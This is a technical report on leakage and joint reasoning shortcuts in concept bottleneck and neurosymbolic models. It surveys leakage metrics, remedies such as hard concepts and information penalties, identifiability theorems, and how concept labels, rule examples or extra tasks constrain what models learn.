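The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows all the true concepts. The second is what remains if they also see the model's scores. To estimate the difference, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from g and another to predict it from g and c, and compare their errors.

They tested the estimate on artificial scores containing known amounts of unrelated information. In nearly all settings, it fell as they reduced the amount. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates, while random forests often gave negative ones, though the true quantity cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on trained bottleneck models, leakage fell as λ rose. All the data were synthetic, so it is still unknown how well the estimates work on photographs.

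Parisini and colleagues instead compare each learned concept with its own true counterpart. Their score for concept-task leakage is

max(0, (I(cᵢ; y) − I(gᵢ; y)) / H(y)),

which is positive if the learned concept reveals more about the label than the true one. Their score for inter-concept leakage does the same for pairs of concepts:

max(0, I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) − I(gᵢ; gⱼ)/√(H(gᵢ)H(gⱼ))).

One of their comparisons shows why accuracy isn't enough to detect leakage. They trained two models on computer-generated images of simple objects, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the first model's accuracy stayed the same, but the second model's fell by 67 percentage points. Since the predicted concepts were already correct, the replacement only removed the extra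 information in the scores, which the second model had relied on to predict labels.

Across eight experimental settings, the concept-task score's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The inter-concept score correlated nearly as strongly in some settings, but its correlation was statistically significant in fewer of them. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the learned scores of the others. Its correlation with the loss ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for models with hard concepts and independent training, which Parisini and colleagues regard as free of leakage by construction.

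### Joint shortcuts with and without leakage

Researchers designed these measures for models with concept annotations. Applying them to joint shortcuts gives mixed results. The calculations below are original to this report.

The conditional measure I(y; c | g) can't detect joint shortcuts. The theory of joint shortcuts assumes that the true concepts determine the label, so H(y | g) is zero, and the measure is zero whatever the model has learned. In practice, an estimate could still be positive if the classifier that receives the true concepts fails to learn the rule. This could well happen with parity, which is harder to compute from ten digit values than from two parities.

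For the same reason, the conditional measure misses some ordinary leakage. Suppose the label is again "at least one concept is true", with two independent concepts that are each true half the time. The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the first ground-truth concept provides 0.31 bits of information about it. If the first learned score reveals the label completely, it contains 0.5 bits more information about the label than that concept does. The concept-task score detects this excess, but the conditional measure is zero because the two ground-truth concepts together already determine the label.

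Comparing concepts one at a time detects some joint shortcuts. Here are three, with all combinations of true concepts equally common. The last two columns give the information about the label, in bits:

| Task | Learned concepts | In the first true concept | In the first learned concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-SumParity | The parity of each digit | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ XOR g₂ | g₁ XOR g₂, and g₂ | 0 | 1 |
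| 2g₁ + g₂ | g₁ XOR g₂, and g₂ | 1 | 1 |

In MNIST-SumParity, a single digit gives no information about whether the sum is odd, and neither does its parity. The two learned parities are independent of each other, as the digits are. Both scores are therefore zero for the collapsed model.

The same goes for concept-task leakage in all 2,703 ways of merging the ten digits. Collapse loses information, whereas leakage means that a learned concept contains more information about the label than its true concept does. This can't happen if the learned concept depends only on that true concept.

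The second row is the entangled solution, in which the extractor outputs the label as its first concept. Neither true bit alone carries any information about the XOR, but the first learned concept determines it completely. Task leakage is therefore one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. The inter-concept score is still zero because g₁ XOR g₂ is independent of g₂.

The third row has the same extractor as the second, but the label is 2g₁ + g₂, which takes the values 0 to 3. The first true bit indicates whether the label is at least 2, and the learned concept indicates whether it is 1 or 2. Each gives one bit of information about the label, so no leakage shows up, although the learned concept is still useless for detecting g₁.

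Gaps in the training data can also produce a false alarm. Suppose MNIST-SumParity lacks the pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The two digits are then slightly dependent, with 0.25 bits of mutual information between them, and so are their parities. The formula divides by entropy, which is about 3.2 bits for a digit but only 0.9 for its parity, because the parity extractor discards information. This lower entropy raises the inter-concept score to about 0.20, even though the extractor hasn't added any information.

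### When the concepts don't determine the label

The theory of joint shortcuts assumes that a correct rule table β* maps the listed concepts to the label. The biopsy model violates this assumption. If tumours of the same grade need different treatments, no such table exists, so there is nothing against which to check a pair of concepts and rules. The conditional measure and the concept-task measure both still work in this situation. In the simplest version, half the patients have cancer that has spread, which alone determines the treatment and is unrelated to the grade. The true grade then contains no information about the treatment, while the leaky score in the example contains one bit, which both measures detect.

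When the listed concepts determine the label, the intended solution fits the training data as well as any joint shortcut. But if the list is too short to determine the label, a leaky model fits better than one that uses only the listed concepts, so training on labels favours the leaky model. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from five datasets and trained models on each with three levels of concept supervision. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases.

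Counting "the cancer has spread" as a ground-truth concept would restore the assumption, but the theory doesn't cover models with too few concepts either.

Leakage can also arise with a complete list of concepts if the inference layer is too simple for the true rule. A linear layer can't express XOR, so the extractor has to compute it, as in the entangled solution. Parisini and colleagues changed the rules of three tasks to make them harder for a linear layer, and leakage rose in seven of nine cases. One of the new rules weakens this evidence somewhat. It amounts to "the third concept and at least one of the other two", which a linear layer can express by giving the third concept double weight, so the layer's poor reported accuracy on the true concepts (69%) needs another explanation.

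### Hard concepts and side channels

The most direct remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the inference layer. In the biopsy example, 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, which removes the hint about spread.

Rounded concepts may still leak information through their errors. If an extractor misreads the grade mainly in patients whose cancer has spread, its mistakes carry information about the spread. An inference layer trained on the extractor's outputs could learn to use that information, but one trained on the true concept values can't. This may be why Mahinpei and colleagues found some leakage in hard concepts, while Parisini and colleagues count hard, independently trained models as free of it.

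Rounding the concepts doesn't remove leaked information from the extractor's scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with images of objects on a robot arm. The scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about a hidden factor, such as the object's horizontal position, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. This figure was the same for an ordinary bottleneck model and for a variant that rounds its concepts. Rounding only keeps this information from the inference layer. In this task, that lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 24.2%, because the listed concepts reveal very little about the label.

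Some designs with hard concepts try to recover part of the lost accuracy. The variant in that test, which Havasi and colleagues proposed, predicts the concepts one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. A correction to one concept can then change the others. A later design gets a similar effect with less computation by learning how the concepts vary together.

Another idea is to add a side channel, a set of units without names or annotations that the inference layer can use alongside the concepts. The extra information can then pass through these units, so the concept scores no longer need to encode it. But Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may rely on the side channel so heavily that it effectively bypasses the concepts.

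Neither remedy does much to prevent joint shortcuts. All the deterministic shortcuts counted earlier use hard concepts, and the truth-table system that picks a single symbol for each digit still collapsed to parities. Without concept annotations, a side channel could make the problem worse, because it could predict the label by itself and leave the concepts arbitrary.

### Penalties on extra information

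Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models don't have a real bottleneck. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from encoding other information. In principle, one score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept.

Their remedy is to penalise I(cⱼ; x | gⱼ), the information that a score cⱼ contains about the input x beyond its own true concept gⱼ. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalise the score's squared distance from it. They also add random noise to every score, which masks slight deviations from the target that could otherwise encode information about something else.

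With the strongest penalty, the information about hidden factors dropped to zero in two sets of computer-generated images, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it only fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. Concept accuracy hardly changed, but label accuracy fell by between two and four percentage points on the photographs and by about 70 or more on the generated images. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts.

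Their measure can miss leakage about the label. In one of the generated datasets, the task is to recognise an object's shape, and the hidden factors are the colours of the floor and walls. With the weakest penalty, the scores contained only 2.5% of the information about those colours, but the model recognised every shape. With the strongest penalty, it recognised 30% of them, about what the concepts alone allow. The weakly penalised scores must therefore have contained information about the shape beyond what the concepts provide.

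Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information the concepts carry about the input, while rewarding accurate concepts and labels. On bird photographs, this lowered the Oracle Impurity Score of a jointly trained soft model from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its label accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. On a dataset of animals, accuracy rose in some models and fell in others. It is unclear why the method works. In some cases the ordinary models compressed the input more than the penalised ones, even though the penalty is meant to increase compression. The main evidence also relies on the impurity score that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable.

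For a model trained on labels alone, a penalty on total information would favour collapsed concepts over correct ones. In MNIST-SumParity, a perfect digit reader retains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about each digit and a parity extractor retains only one bit, yet both can predict the labels perfectly. The penalty proposed by Almudévar and colleagues wouldn't favour collapse, but it requires the true value of every concept during training.

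### Is leakage harmful?

The critics' strongest evidence comes from correcting a model's concepts. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model can increase its errors. Skirzyński and colleagues isolated the cause with their fictional robots, which belong to one of two types. In one experiment, they trained a bottleneck model on concept labels from a model that matches images with text. The bottleneck model classified 71.9% of robots correctly, but only 53.6% after the researchers corrected all the concepts. When they instead rounded the model's own concept predictions to yes or no, accuracy dropped by a similar amount. Rounding didn't change whether any prediction was a yes or a no, so the model must have relied on information that rounding removes.

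Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do this but denies that it has to. He mainly argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage "benign" if the representation contains all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack, and if the information specific to each concept is in the part that a correction replaces. A correction then changes the concept and leaves everything else in place.

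To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error on the label when every listed concept has its correct value. The model has to learn to predict well both before and after corrections.

He tested it on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had a side channel of 500 units and the extra training term. The other was an independently trained model with minimal leakage:

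| | Side channel and extra term | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (ROC-AUC, where 100% is perfect) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with the side channel also improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. He then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra term, the average was only 2.0.

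These results show that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections. They are weaker evidence that people can understand its predictions. Five large weights may coincide while hundreds of small weights on the side channel add up to a large effect, and much of the model's 26-point advantage must come from information that isn't in the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But if the inference layer receives only hard concepts, a person can work out its prediction exactly from those concepts, even when the prediction is wrong. Restricting the layer in this way makes the explanation complete but the model less accurate.

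A model can respond well to corrections without using its concepts properly. Espinosa Zarlenga cites concept embedding models as leaky models that respond well. For each concept, these models compute two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector that matches the true value. Because training includes random corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the label into the vector that a correction would select. A correction then raises accuracy partly for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets.

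Leakage may also fail to make up for a missing concept when the data change. In another experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that were absent from training and from the list of concepts. Three designs that let extra information through didn't beat an ordinary network, even with every concept corrected. A separate classifier trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the shape of those feet from the concept embedding model's vectors with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on the familiar feet were much less reliable on the new ones, so the vectors contained the information in a form that the model hadn't learned to use. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such worries about changing data and spurious features legitimate, but regards them as problems of neural networks in general.

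His extra training term had some effect even on an ordinary network with no penalty for wrong concepts. During training, he set 22 of the network's units to the true concept values while it predicted the species. Afterwards, the units' own outputs matched the concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 81%, where chance is 50%. This is still a form of concept supervision, because it requires the true concept values, which aren't available when a model is trained on labels alone.

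## When labels alone determine both concepts and rules

Labels alone are sometimes enough for a model to learn both its concepts and its rules. On MNIST-Add, the bottleneck model and the truth table learned to read digits and add them without any digit labels. Statisticians call a guarantee of such a result identifiability. The training data identify the concepts and the rules if every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. A perfect fit means the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 on an unlimited supply of examples.

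Bortolotti and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds under certain conditions. Like their counting theorem, the result assumes that the input determines the ground-truth concepts and that the concepts determine the label. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality, the task has no joint shortcuts at all, so every model that fits perfectly has the intended semantics.

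The theorem is useful because researchers can count only the deterministic shortcuts. There are infinitely many non-deterministic ones, since an extractor can divide its probability among concept values in infinitely many ways.

### What extremality requires

Extremality concerns the label probabilities when the extractor is unsure. Take two combinations of concept values, c and c′, that lead to different labels, and suppose the extractor gives c a probability of λ and c′ the rest. Extremality requires that, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

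max over y of ω(λc + (1 − λ)c′)ᵧ < the larger of max over y of ω(c)ᵧ and max over y of ω(c′)ᵧ,

where ω is the inference layer and the subscript y picks out the probability of label y. In words, hedging between two combinations with different labels must leave the model less confident than the more confident of the two combinations would.

In MNIST-Add, the digits (0, 1) sum to 1 and (0, 2) sum to 2. If the extractor gives these pairs probabilities of 60% and 40%, a layer based on probabilistic logic gives the same probabilities to the sums 1 and 2. Its highest label probability is then 60%, lower than the 100% it gives when the extractor is certain of either pair, as extremality requires.

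A layer that first picks the more likely combination and then looks up its sum violates extremality, because it would give the sum 1 a probability of 100% despite the extractor's uncertainty. With such a layer, an extractor whose confidence never exceeds 60% could fit the training data as well as one whose confidence is always 100%.

### How the proof works

The proof has five steps:

1. The concepts determine the label, so a perfect fit requires a probability of 1 for the correct label on practically every input.
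2. Every cell of the rule table that the model uses must therefore contain a single label with certainty. If there were an unused cell, one could put a wrong label in it without affecting the fit. That would create a deterministic joint shortcut, and the theorem assumes there are none.
3. Suppose the extractor's answers are not always firm and consistent, so that its concept map is a mixture of a deterministic map α₁ that fits the table and another map α₂ that doesn't. Then for some combination g in the training data, α₁ and α₂ lead to different labels.
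4. The extractor can produce this mixture in two ways. It may give firm answers but treat some drawings of g according to α₁ and others according to α₂, in which case it gets the latter wrong. Or it may split its probability on a single drawing, in which case extremality keeps the probability of the label below 1. Neither gives a perfect fit.
5. Only deterministic concept maps remain, and since there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, all those that fit have the intended semantics.

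Step 3 takes for granted that only one concept map fits a given table. This isn't always true, and two-bit XOR is an exception.

### Which inference layers qualify

Layers based on probabilistic logic provably satisfy extremality, whether a person supplies the rules or the model learns them. Such a layer outputs a weighted average of the label probabilities for c and c′, which can be as peaked as the more peaked of the two distributions only if both peak at the same label.

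Deep Symbolic Learning, the truth-table system, satisfies the theorem's assumptions, although it appears to violate them in the way described above by picking the most likely symbol for each image. Bortolotti and colleagues treat this choice as the last step of the extractor, so the table receives only definite values. Averaged over many drawings of the same digits, the system then behaves like a probabilistic table. Self-explaining networks don't satisfy the assumptions, so their middling concept score on MNIST-Add (0.80) doesn't contradict the theorem.

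Bottleneck models are less clear-cut. Their softmax function never outputs a probability of exactly 1, so they can approach a perfect fit but never reach it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for a special case with two conditions on the weights for each concept combination:

- One label's weight exceeds all the others by at least log M, for some large number M.
- The other labels' weights differ from each other by at most log M.

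With 19 possible sums and M = 1,000, such a layer gives its most likely label a probability of at least 1/(1 + 18/1,000), or 98.2%.

They also checked a trained bottleneck model with one weight for each combination of digit pair and sum. After 150 passes through the MNIST-Add training data, it satisfied extremality for 95% of the pairs of digit combinations with different sums. For the other 5%, hedging raised the highest label probability by at most 0.00138.

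These figures sound reassuring, but they show only whether confidence falls, and the size of the fall also matters. A hand-made example makes this clear. Let the layer give each possible sum s the score κ(2st − s²), where t is the total of the two digit values and κ is a large constant. This score is highest when s equals t. If the extractor is unsure, the layer uses the average total, because the score is linear in t. Now take a shared extractor that uses only the values 0 and 9, and gives 9 a probability of d/9 when it sees the digit d:

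| Digit | Probability of "0" | Probability of "9" | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

For images of a 3 and an 8, the average total is 11, so the layer assigns the highest probability to 11. It gets every sum right, with the same confidence as if the extractor had identified the digits perfectly. But the extractor's most likely value is wrong for eight of the ten digits.

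This layer technically satisfies extremality. If the extractor splits its probability equally between totals of 5 and 7, the confidence in the answer 6 is lower than for a definite total, but only by about e^(−36κ), which is far too little to affect training. This difference approaches zero as κ grows and the layer approaches a perfect fit. The two conditions on the weights exclude this layer because its weights for the losing sums differ far too much from each other.

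The bottleneck model in the test could represent this solution, since it has a weight for every digit pair and sum. There is no evidence that the model learned this solution, but the version trained without the entropy term did rely on the extractor's exact probabilities, perhaps in a similar way.

### When the extractor can read everything at once

The theorem also requires that the task have no deterministic joint shortcuts. Almost no task meets this requirement when the extractor is unrestricted, meaning that it can use the whole input to output any concept.

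Let G be the set of all concept combinations, and let φ be any one-to-one map from G onto itself. An unrestricted extractor can use φ as its concept map. A learned rule table can then undo it:

β(c) = β*(φ⁻¹(c)), so that β(φ(g)) = β*(g) for every g.

This pair labels everything correctly. With |G| combinations there are |G|! such maps, and most of them are not renamings:

| Ground-truth concepts | Combinations | One-to-one maps | Intended |
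|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |
| Two bits | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Three bits | 8 | 40,320 | 48 |
| Two digits | 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹³ |

For example, an extractor for MNIST-Add might output (4, 4) when given a 3 and an 8, output (3, 8) when given two 4s, and identify the digits in every other pair correctly. The rule table then only has to swap the sums in those two cells to predict the correct labels. The extractor has not simply renamed the digits, because a renamed 3 would have the same new name in every pair. The same construction works for any task with at least two concepts.

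More informative labels don't rule out any of the |G|! maps. All of them still fit when every combination has its own label, as in the earlier example with the label 2g₁ + g₂. Less informative labels add solutions in which the extractor merges combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues get the same number in an appendix, where they consider adding tasks until the labels distinguish all combinations.

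With a learned table and an unrestricted extractor, the theorem therefore applies only to tasks with a single concept that has a different label for each of its values, which makes the concept the label renamed. Labels cannot identify two or more concepts without concept labels or restrictions on what the extractor or the inference layer can do.

### When the extractor reads each object separately

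A shared extractor is such a restriction, and it is enough for sums. The hand calculation below is for a layer based on probabilistic logic. It assumes that all 100 digit pairs occur in training and that the two drawings in a pair are independent.

For each digit d, let V(d) be the set of values that the extractor gives positive probability on an appreciable share of the drawings of d. This set contains one value if the extractor always assigns probability 1 to the same value for d, and several if it splits its probability between values or favours different values for different drawings.

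When the digits d and e appear together, every cell with its row in V(d) and its column in V(e) contributes to the label probability for some drawings. A perfect fit therefore requires all these cells to contain d + e. Suppose V(3) and V(4) shared a value u, and let w be any value in V(3). The pair (3, 3) would require the cell (u, w) to contain 6, and the pair (4, 3) would require it to contain 7. So V(3) and V(4) can't overlap, and the same argument applies to any two different digits.

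There are ten digits and ten values, so ten sets that don't overlap must contain exactly one value each. The extractor therefore always gives a digit the same value, and no two digits share one. Each cell of the table then corresponds to one pair of digits and must contain their sum. Only the choice of names can vary, so every perfect fit has the intended semantics.

The argument uses only the fact that, in addition, replacing one digit with another changes the label for at least some pairs. Two values are interchangeable if replacing one with the other never changes the label. When all combinations occur in training and no two values are interchangeable, a shared extractor can only rename the values. In MNIST-SumParity, 3 and 5 are interchangeable, so the extractor can merge them.

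This gives a quick test for a known rule with full training data, since ten digits form only 45 pairs to compare. The question is much harder in general. Takemura and colleagues, who regard the identifiability theorem as complementary to their own work, prove that deciding whether supplied rules leave any shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts in every case. Counting them is among the hardest problems in a class called #P.

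### Two names for the same table

Two-bit XOR with a shared extractor also has no deterministic joint shortcuts. But Bortolotti and colleagues wrote their published proof for unrestricted maps, and it doesn't apply directly here, for two reasons.

One problem is that two concept maps fit the same table. An extractor can read both bits correctly or flip both, and the XOR table gives the right label either way. The proof considers only mixtures of a map that fits and a map that doesn't. Extremality applies only to combinations with different labels, so it doesn't cover a mixture of the correct and flipped maps, which never changes the label.

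The other problem is that the proof builds every possible concept map out of deterministic ones. A shared extractor that assigns 60% probability to the correct value of each bit will sometimes misread one image and not the other. This flips one position but not the other, which a deterministic shared extractor never does, so the count of deterministic shortcuts doesn't cover that map.

The argument with the sets V(d) avoids both problems. If V(0) and V(1) shared a value u, and w were any value in V(0), then the pair (0, 0) would require the cell (u, w) to contain 0 and the pair (1, 0) would require it to contain 1. So the sets don't overlap, and each contains one of the two values. The extractor therefore either reads all the bits correctly or flips them all, and both count as intended semantics when the rules are learned. The theorem's conclusion is true for XOR, although its proof doesn't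 establish it.

The two images must be sampled independently. Suppose that the same person always writes both digits of a pair, and that some people's handwriting slants to the left. A shared extractor could read upright digits correctly and flip slanted ones. Within each pair it would flip both bits or neither, so all its labels would be right. But the bit it assigned to a digit would depend on who wrote it, and no single renaming could fix that. This is a joint shortcut, even though the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality. Pairing the images at random would rule it out, because some pairs would then contain one slanted digit and one upright one.

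Sums don't have this weakness. If the extractor swapped 3 and 8 for some writers, two 3s from those writers would map to the cell (8, 8), and so would two 8s from anyone else. The correct sums are 6 and 16, but the cell can hold only one value. This problem arises only when the table has a symmetry, as XOR does.

A similar mixture is possible if the extractor can output linked probabilities for the two bits. For two images of a 0, it could give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of one half each and exclude the other combinations, and the label would still be certain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) shows that when the rules are supplied, under mild assumptions, every perfect fit is a mixture of deterministic fits. A model that predicts its concepts independently commits to one of these without evidence favoring it, so the paper recommends equal uncertainty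 among the deterministic fits.

That advice makes sense when a person has fixed the names and the labels aren't enough to determine which reading is correct. When the model learns its own rules, the names are arbitrary, so committing to one set does no harm. Hedging loses information, because the half-and-half extractor gives the same output for two 0s as for two 1s.

### Noisy labels and ambiguous inputs

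If some labels are wrong, the proof fails at its first step because the best possible model no longer gives any label a probability of 1. Different explanations can then fit the same noisy data.

Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in two-bit XOR are wrong. One model reads every bit with certainty, and each cell of its table gives the correct label a probability of 90%. Another has the exact XOR table, but its extractor is only 94.7% sure of each bit. The second model's label is right if it reads both bits correctly or both incorrectly, which has a probability of

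0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90.

The two models predict the same label probabilities for every pair, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The noise is in the rules in one model and in perception in the other. This case is mild, because the most likely concept values are correct in both models. But the second model doesn't have the intended semantics, and anyone who took its concept probabilities literally would conclude that the images were hard to read. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that noisy labels can make shortcuts impossible to deal with even when the rules are fixed.

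Ambiguous inputs cause a different problem, because even the best possible extractor then fails the definition of intended semantics. Suppose 4s and 9s are equally common, and 2% of 4s look exactly like 2% of 9s. The best an extractor can do with such an image is to give each digit a probability of one half. Its concept map then sends a 4 to the value 4 with probability 99% and to 9 with probability 1%, which is neither the identity nor a renaming. Handling this case would require a looser definition that compares the model with the best possible extractor.

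Marconato and colleagues start their overview by assuming only that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. This weaker assumption permits both kinds of uncertainty. From it they show that, even when the rules are supplied, if two different distributions over concepts lead to the same label probabilities, the labels can't determine which one the extractor should output. For their positive result, a version of the identifiability theorem for supplied rules, they return to the assumptions of clean labels and unambiguous inputs.

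### Finite data and imperfect training

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. When the rules are supplied, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 how much data a shared extractor needs. Marconato and colleagues explain that this result requires a condition: whenever all k objects in an input have the same value, the label determines that value. This holds for sums but not for XOR.

Under this condition, the share of misread concepts is at most on the order of the kth root of the share of wrong labels, because a misreading is sure to produce a wrong label only if it affects all k objects in the same way. If an extractor misreads a fraction q of the drawings of some digit as one particular other digit, it misreads both images in a pair of that digit this way with a probability of about q². With two digits, a label error of 1% therefore guarantees only that the concept error is at most on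 the order of 10%, up to a constant factor that depends on the task. The number of training examples needed grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the acceptable concept error, so halving ε takes about four times as many examples for two objects and 16 times as many for four.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth also have some results for unknown rules, but Marconato and colleagues say that a statistical theory of joint shortcuts is still missing. No published bound therefore gives how close a model must come to a perfect fit before its concepts and rules are approximately right.

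The theorem considers only whether a combination occurs in training, not how often. Suppose that, in XOR with a shared extractor, pairs with a 0 first and a 1 second make up 0.1% of the data. In theory, the labels then identify the rule. But a model whose only error is labeling these pairs 0 is right 99.9% of the time, and only about 42 of 42,000 training examples would contradict it. If training stops there, the model reads every digit correctly but has the wrong rule.

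A model can have high label accuracy and still fit poorly, as the bottleneck model did without the entropy term. Judging training by the likelihood is safer, with a separate value for each combination of concepts where the combinations are known.

### Related results on identifiability

Independent component analysis and causal representation learning have addressed similar questions for longer. The first separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. The second tries to recover the variables that produced an observation, such as the positions of the objects in an image. Both usually guarantee recovery only up to the order and scale of the variables, just as intended semantics holds only up to the order and names of the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues say that their theorem differs from most of this work because it covers discrete concepts and also identifies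 the rules. Earlier results that use labels mostly concern continuous variables and a linear inference layer.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, study the case without labels. They are motivated by sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for readable concepts in a neural network's internal activity and can find very different ones in the same data when started from different random numbers. In their framework, the concepts come from some distribution, and a second, possibly random process turns them into the observed features. Both the distribution and the process are unknown.

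They give an example with two concept values, a and b, and two features, u and v, each occurring half the time. In one explanation, each concept value always produces its own feature. In the other, a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while b always produces v. Both explanations produce the same data, but v identifies the concept value under the first and leaves a and b equally likely under the second. No relabelling turns one explanation into the other. As with the noisy XOR labels, we can't tell from the data where the randomness comes from.

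Their main theorem reduces identifiability to the overlap of two sets of changes to the concepts. The first set contains the changes compatible with the assumptions about the concepts' distribution, and the second contains those compatible with the assumptions about how concepts produce features. Only changes that belong to both sets go undetected, so proving a guarantee means showing that the overlap contains only harmless relabellings.

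The same reasoning explains why a shared extractor works for sums. With a learned table, the MNIST-Add labels permit any one-to-one map of the 100 digit pairs, as well as maps that merge pairs with equal sums. The shared extractor permits any map that treats each digit separately, including those that merge digits. Only renamings of the digits satisfy both restrictions.

Assumptions about the rules can also narrow the possibilities. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that one can recover which concepts are connected to which classes, up to the order of the concepts. The proof shows that any alternative explanation must contain all the true connections, apart from the order. A preference for few connections then excludes any extra ones. This wouldn't work for two-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor. The label depends on both true bits, but an extractor that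 outputs the XOR itself as its first concept needs only one connection to the label, so a preference for few connections would select the shortcut.

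## What concept labels, rule examples and further tasks must cover

Training labels determine both concepts and rules only in favourable cases, such as sums with a shared extractor. Most tasks need extra data, and Bortolotti and colleagues discuss three kinds. Concept labels give the true concept values of an input, for example that two images show a 3 and an 8. Rule examples need no image and pair true concept values with the correct label, for example 3 and 8 with "odd". Further tasks attach another label to the same kind of input, such as the sum of the digits as well as its parity.

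### Three constraints

The original condition, β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support, still applies. Each kind of data adds another:

- Concept labels require αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every labelled concept i and every combination g that has labels.
- Rule examples require β(g) = β*(g) for every combination g among the examples.
- A further task with correct table γ* requires γ(α(g)) = γ*(g) for every g that has a label for that task. The model learns a second table γ but has to use the same concept map α.

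If concept labels cover every concept and every combination, α must be the identity. If rule examples cover every combination, β must equal β*. If further tasks together give every combination its own set of labels, α can't merge any combinations, but an unrestricted extractor can still permute them in |G|! ways.

Two-bit XOR is small enough to compare these by hand. The following counts are not published results. They assume an unrestricted extractor, a learned table and training data with all four combinations:

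| Extra data | Fitting pairs | Intended | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 8 | 160 |
| Second task: g₁ AND g₂ | 120 | 8 | 112 |
| Second task: the value of g₁ | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| All four rule examples | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Concept labels for g₁ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Concept labels for g₁, and all four rule examples | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two rows use the same annotations, the value of g₁ for every input. Using them as a second task leaves 16 shortcuts, because the model can compute g₁ from any combination of its concepts. Using them as concept labels leaves two, because the first concept itself must equal g₁. The second concept is the XOR of the bits in one of these shortcuts and its opposite in the other. Adding rule examples excludes both, because if the first concept is g₁ and the rule table is XOR, the second concept must be g₂.

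The number of intended pairs falls because concept labels and rule examples use people's names for the values. Most renamings no longer fit.

### Why correct rules leave the concepts open

Providing rule examples for all 100 digit pairs in MNIST-SumParity has the same effect as writing the parity rule by hand, so ordinary reasoning shortcuts remain. With a shared extractor and all pairs in the training data, the number of joint shortcuts falls from 1.8 × 10³² to 39,004,900, mostly because the examples rule out different ways of filling unused table cells. All 2,703 ways of merging the ten digits remain, because each is compatible with a correct parity table.

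Consistent with this, DeepProbLog read the digits badly in the experiments even though it has the complete rule. Giving the bottleneck model rule examples on MNIST-SumParity and Clevr did not improve its concepts or rules, and Bortolotti and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

### Which further tasks help

A further task helps if it separates values that the first task treats alike. In MNIST-SumParity, 3 and 5 are interchangeable because the label depends only on the digits' parities. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second separates them. The answer is yes for (5, 3) and no for (3, 3), so a model that merges 3 and 5 must get one of these pairs wrong. The same argument works for any two digits, so with a shared extractor and all pairs in the data, this one question is enough to keep all ten digits apart. Asking whether the product of the digits is odd wouldn't separate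 3 from 5, because that answer also depends only on parities.

In the driving example, labels that show when an ambulance may drive on in an emergency would separate pedestrians from red lights.

Learning several tasks perfectly is equivalent to learning one task that combines their rules, so anyone who knows the rules can check in advance which concept values remain interchangeable. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that finding enough different tasks that use the same concepts can be hard. Adding new labels to the same images also doesn't fill gaps in what the images show. If no image shows an even digit followed by an odd one, the comparison task can teach the model to read every digit but still leave the parity label for those pairs undetermined.

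### Perfect concepts with a gap in the data

Concept labels have the same limitation. The biased version of MNIST-SumParity, which allows a model to subtract parities, omits the 25 pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model that reads digits perfectly never uses those cells in its rule table during training, so each can contain a 0 or a 1. That leaves 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 tables that fit the data equally well, only one of which is correct.

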